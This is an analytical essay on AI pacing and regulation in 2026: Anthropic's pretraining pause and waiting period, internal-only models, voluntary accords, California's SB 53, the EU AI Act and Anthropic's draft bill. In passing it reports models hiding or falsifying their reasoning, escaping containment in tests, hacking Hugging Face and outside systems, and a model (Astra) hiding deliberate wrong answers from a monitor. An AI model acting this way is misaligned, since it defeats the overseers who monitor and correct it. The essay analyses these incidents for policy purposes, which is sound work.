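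The pretraining delay was the year's only large halt not forced by an accident or alarming test result. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had raised its standards for alignment and for the security of its model weights, and needed time to meet them. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Readers of the forum LessWrong wondered how much Anthropic was giving up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. Neither argument is conclusive, because outsiders can't check how Anthropic uses its chips.

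The transfer of staff is more convincing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. That is only about 2% of the company, but many came from the teams that make its models more capable, and a company making a merely symbolic gesture would probably not have moved them.

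Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is poor evidence that the delay cost the company little, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have made its unreleased models look more valuable. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

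Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the cost. Its revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter. If that pace continued and the delay pushed all later growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be lower by

1 − 1.47^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

where 13 is the number of weeks in a quarter. The real loss should be much smaller. Anthropic can still sell its existing models and improve them through post-training. Smaller-scale research also continues, and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to a footnote by Amodei that Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes.

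### Six weeks for the company, two or three days for the technology

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, instead estimated how long the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days in the group's model, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

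Both assessments can be right. Every week that a company waits reduces its commercial lead over the next company. But when AI becomes dangerous depends on the whole body of research, most of which continues during a pretraining delay. Researchers can still run small experiments and find better training methods. The large run in January can use what they have learned, so it may produce a better model than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

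The 14-day waiting period could matter more, although it looks like the smaller sacrifice. Anthropic says it will not use a new frontier model for capabilities research in the first two weeks after training. Lifland estimates that keeping to this wait throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

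The wait applies to each new model, and each model helps to build the next, so the delays add up. By Lifland's figures, the first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by nearly two.

All these numbers are medians from very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and the estimate for 14 days is of little use if the experiment ends after one or two models. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has some reason to find a six-week delay inadequate. But it praised the waiting period, and its main point, that stopping one training run does not stop the research behind it, does not depend on its exact model.

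### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before Amodei's announcement, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

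The two dozen sources were anonymous, and their views do not show how many of the several thousand employees agree with them. But many employees own stock that would lose value if the companies stopped releasing models, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as self-interest.

Neither company told Axios that the fears were baseless. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its earlier decision to delay pretraining, and a spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

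That last remark answers a proposal that some people at both companies were discussing, to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's staff can still give it access to their code and computers, and the model can still escape a test environment or be stolen. An unreleased model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

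A developer can also use a withheld model to speed up its own research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its internal projects, up from less than 10% before early 2025, according to an Anthropic document that Fudan University summarised. The figure does not distinguish released models from unreleased ones, and more code doesn't always mean more progress. Still, it shows how much a developer can gain from a model without selling it. Mills also reports that a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, using an unreleased research version of Claude.

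If a model is valuable mainly because it helps build a better one, a company can keep it from customers and lose little of its advantage over competitors. A restricted release that looks cautious may then only move competition between companies out of public view, where outside researchers can't study the models and customers can't complain about them.

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to customers. Anthropic's waiting period and its limits on staff use also address the internal risk. But two weeks is a short time to learn whether a new model can be trusted with research on its successor. According to one tester, some of GPT-4's dangers came to light only after two months.

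### How long a leader can wait

Suppose a company leads by 13 weeks and stops all its work on capabilities for six. The world reaches the next level of capability six weeks later than it would have done, and the company keeps a lead of seven weeks. If it stops for 26 weeks, the delay to the world is only 13, because a competitor gets there first. In general,

delay to the frontier = the leader's pause or its lead, whichever is shorter

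A company acting alone can therefore gain at most a few months. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would probably take many years, and that this is why his group wants an agreement that includes China.

Open-weight models set another limit. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The two estimates may differ partly because Raschka's comparison leaves out unreleased models.

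With a three-month gap between closed and open-weight models, customers of a company that held back its closed models for long could get something similar elsewhere, often for less. The gap in dangerous skills may be wider. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Restricting a model like Mythos could therefore give defenders about half a year to repair their software before anyone can download a model with similar hacking skills. Project Glasswing used such a period, but the restriction would help much less if the participating organisations were slow to act.

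Withholding a model also hurts its developer a little less than these gaps suggest, because competitors can't train their own models on the answers of a model they can't access. Keeping a new Claude off the market protects it from this kind of copying, which Anthropic complained about in February.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post used made-up odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop for longer. If things have an 80% chance of going well with Anthropic in the race and a 60% chance without it, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument leaves out the chance that others would follow. Suppose everything goes well if all the companies stop, and q is the probability that Anthropic's stopping would cause the rest to stop. Stopping then gives a chance of q + 0.6(1 − q), which is better than 80% if q is above one half. The case against stopping alone therefore depends on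 competitors being unlikely to follow, as well as on Anthropic's belief that it is the more careful company.

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down, and by 5 December no major competitor had announced that it would. Rojas noted that OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent updates. Five days is too little time to judge, but no developer visibly followed the earlier halts either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, when OpenAI stopped its training, and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, when OpenAI restarted it. OpenAI's halt came soon after Amodei's first essay calling for a slower pace, but OpenAI stopped because of its own model's internet access.

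Mowshowitz observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes a short-term sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The same could be said of OpenAI in 2026. Its two halts both followed incidents it could not ignore and lasted about 25 days in total.

OpenAI has proposed shared safety checks instead of a matching delay. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says pausing brought a competitive disadvantage and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. It wants developers to agree on limits that none would exceed without showing that their safeguards work. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet said where the limit would be or how a developer would pass the check.

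## From voluntary promises to legal duties

A law could impose the kind of shared limit that OpenAI wants developers to agree on, even on companies that refused to agree. A developer that obeyed would not fall behind a careless competitor. In Gan's model, a rule that binds all three labs reduces the risk far more than restraint by one lab.

A researcher who finds a dangerous ability in a model usually has to convince the executives who want to launch it. If a law required the model to pass a test first, failing would delay the launch whatever the executives thought. Few current tests are good enough to serve as a legal requirement.

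### What a regulator needs from a test

If a test result stops a company from launching a model, the company may well go to court. The regulator would then have to show that the test measures a real danger and that another evaluator would get the same result, but most of the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues examined did not run without changes. The regulator would also need some assurance that the models that passed had not cheated, and Astra could hide most of its deliberate wrong answers from a monitor when told to.

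If dangerous models are rare, even an accurate test can flag more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so if a regulator blocked every flagged model, about two-thirds of the blocked models would be safe. If the regulator blocked only models that were also flagged by a second, equally accurate test that made unrelated mistakes, about 81% of the blocked models would be dangerous. Repeating the first test would help much less, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

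It also matters who chooses the evaluator. A developer that can try several evaluators needs only one to pass its model. If five evaluators each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass it.

These difficulties help explain why governments have mostly asked companies to promise, publish and report, and have seldom required them to pass anything.

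### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to make eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models before release, share information about risks, protect models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made audio and images, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

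Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

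The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
| --- | --- |
| Report what its model can do | 16 |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 |
| Share information about risks through an industry forum | 7 |
| Test for all the dangers listed in the commitments | 2 |
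| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to sell the model. Companies scored lowest on protection against theft, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. They scored next lowest on rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34%.

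A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a detailed account of a company's security could help thieves. But the White House had set up no other way to check compliance, so the public could not tell a company that kept quiet for good reasons from one that had done nothing.

The high scores are also weak evidence that the promises worked. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, those companies would have done much of what they promised anyway.

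### The White House accord

In September 2026, after models from several companies had reached outside systems during tests, the Trump administration also turned to voluntary promises. President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up.

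Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack into other systems. A separate internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

This is more specific than much of the 2023 text, but it has the same weakness. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the accord mentions no consequences for companies that fall short, and that they can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord leaves open whether the measures should later become law.

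Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for accepting responsibility. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls do little good if executives can ignore the findings, so the board committee may be the most valuable of the four layers. As in Gan's model, the accord does nothing to slow the race.

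### What California and the EU require

Binding rules already exist in California and the European Union. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

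The California column below follows the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and, for the penalty, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes "systemic risk" and adds safety duties |
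| Tests and reports | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Test for systemic risks and reduce them, and send regulators a framework and a report on each model |
| Outside testing | Developers describe how they use third parties | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
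| Who checks | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both laws use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in for danger. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule suggests, crosses the EU's threshold at about 290 billion parameters and California's at about 910 billion, assuming six operations per parameter for each token. Computation is easy to measure before training ends, but it's a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on a larger one's output could acquire dangerous skills while staying below both thresholds.

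The largest EU fine is far larger than California's $1 million penalty. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, or $1 million about every eight minutes, and the largest EU fine would be about $2 billion. A company could treat the California penalty as a minor expense, though it would also have to worry about publicity and repeated violations.

The EU code is also more detailed about the quality of tests. It requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and requires developers to guard against models that deceive their testers. These requirements do not make such tests available, but a developer can no longer satisfy the regulator by reporting whichever score looks best.

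### Whether the laws changed anything

SB 53 mostly made existing practices compulsory. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks. More importantly, a large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI might have broken the law this way by releasing its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

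OpenAI faces this accusation only because it made a specific commitment. Since the law enforces companies' own promises, a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to write a vaguer framework. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The public learns little about models that developers use only in-house. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model, but it only has to send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

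The law also did not cover the most prominent accident of its first year. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks narrowing the law was a mistake. For most kinds of incident, SB 53 requires a report only after a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also requires one when a model deceives its own developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. A hack of another company that injures nobody may therefore not have to be reported.

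Commercial pressure can weaken a safety law before it constrains any company. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. An earlier version also required outside audits, starting in 2030 to give what the Assembly called a "nascent industry" of auditors time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. OpenAI had opposed the bill, and legislators presumably wanted to avoid another veto.

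In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general opened a formal investigation of the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). OpenAI changed its position after an accident that had already embarrassed it, so its request is poor evidence that the law had persuaded it.

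The EU's code may have led to more disclosure. OpenAI published its long account of Astra's falling monitorability after the code had begun to require reports to regulators, though the company had its own reasons to publish. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge that power's effect fairly.

New York and Illinois have meanwhile followed California's example and enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

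### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposed federal rules that go much further. The table draws on Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

| Principle | What companies would have to do | Closest rule in California or the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents | SB 53's reports on releases and internal use |
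| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by the government or licensed third parties, with the government able to block a release or internal training | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have | The EU code's outside testing |
| Speed limit | Wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | None |
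| Pacing | Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | None |

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation. Most outside testers get a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch staff design a test and see a bad result before anyone decided how to describe it. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. A statute would stop a company from sending them away after an unwelcome report, but it would not prevent them from growing too friendly with the staff, a familiar problem for government examiners inside large American banks.

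The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own abilities without people. Enforcing it requires a definition of "significantly greater capabilities". If the law applied only to improvements of 10% or more on some scale, a company could make ten improvements of 5% each and have a model 63% better without ever waiting. Regulators could close that loophole by counting improvements cumulatively, but they would still need reliable tests of capability and evaluators embedded in the company to see how staff used each model.

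Amodei also wants the government to follow a defined procedure before it blocks a model, so that it cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic has a direct interest in this, because the Trump administration made the company take Claude Fable offline in June.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Six weeks before the essay, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

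Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with standards or licences | Required, but they could certify themselves |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

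Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that self-certified auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". A developer could then choose a lenient evaluator even if most were strict.

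Hashim concludes that Anthropic's business interests won, although he credits the draft with good provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Cimino also promised to revise the language on state laws.

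Amodei's later principles address some of the criticism by calling for licensed evaluators and a broader power to block models. But the essay commits Anthropic to very little, whereas Congress could have passed the draft. Until Anthropic circulates a stronger bill, the draft is better evidence than the essay of the regulation the company would actively seek.

### Who gains from the rules

Critics of such proposals often suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them in their own favor. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage.

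Compliance costs favour large companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's current annualised revenue, but 4% for a company with revenue of $500 million. SB 53 limits this problem by exempting smaller developers from its most demanding duties. Rules that require a developer to monitor or withdraw a model would be harder on open-weight developers of any size, since they cannot recall downloaded copies.

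A speed limit that applied only at the frontier would slow the leaders and let open-weight competitors catch up, so it is hard to explain as protection from those competitors. But Amodei also wants stronger controls on chip exports to China, blocks on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, and action against developers who copy American models through distillation. These measures would hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals even if Congress never passed the speed limit, so the package's commercial effect depends heavily on which parts become law.

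Experts also move between the companies and the organizations that advise on regulating them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives developers' reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Regulators need such experts, but these moves give readers a reason to check the report's advice against that of people with no such ties.

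### Acting on incomplete evidence

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence, since it lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state information to check them. They also say California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

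This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it's less persuasive as a reason to require nothing more, because companies have little commercial reason to develop a test that could block a launch. A law could set a duty now and let regulators update the tests as the science improves. Anthropic's draft did not allow the Commerce Department to make such updates, which Hashim considered indefensible given how fast the company expects AI to advance.

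Competition with China is a harder objection, because an American law cannot bind Chinese developers. A wait of up to 90 days is about as long as the lead of the best public closed models over Chinese open-weight ones. The two periods are not directly comparable, because a company could sell its new model at once and would only have to delay using it for research. But the delays would add up over several models. Amodei argues that export controls and better security would preserve enough of a lead to allow for the slower pace. That depends on how well the controls work, and Chinese developers have already found ways to copy Claude's answers. Amodei also supports talks with China on safety, and welcomed White House steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

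In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. On this view, a hospital's rules for using a model may matter more than a two-month delay in building the next one. The three writers want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

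Their argument is strongest for effects that require people to adopt AI, such as changes in employment or medicine. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an agent can break into a company's network without waiting for the company to reorganise. Resilience still helps there, since a well-defended network is harder to enter whichever country the model comes from. A legislature could pursue both approaches, and it could fund defences for hospitals or power grids without a perfect test of a model's danger.

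In the United States, politics may settle the question of legal duties before science does. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects Trump to veto any regulation they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. If they do, the details of the legislation will matter as much as the vote, because both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would replace the state laws that already bind developers.
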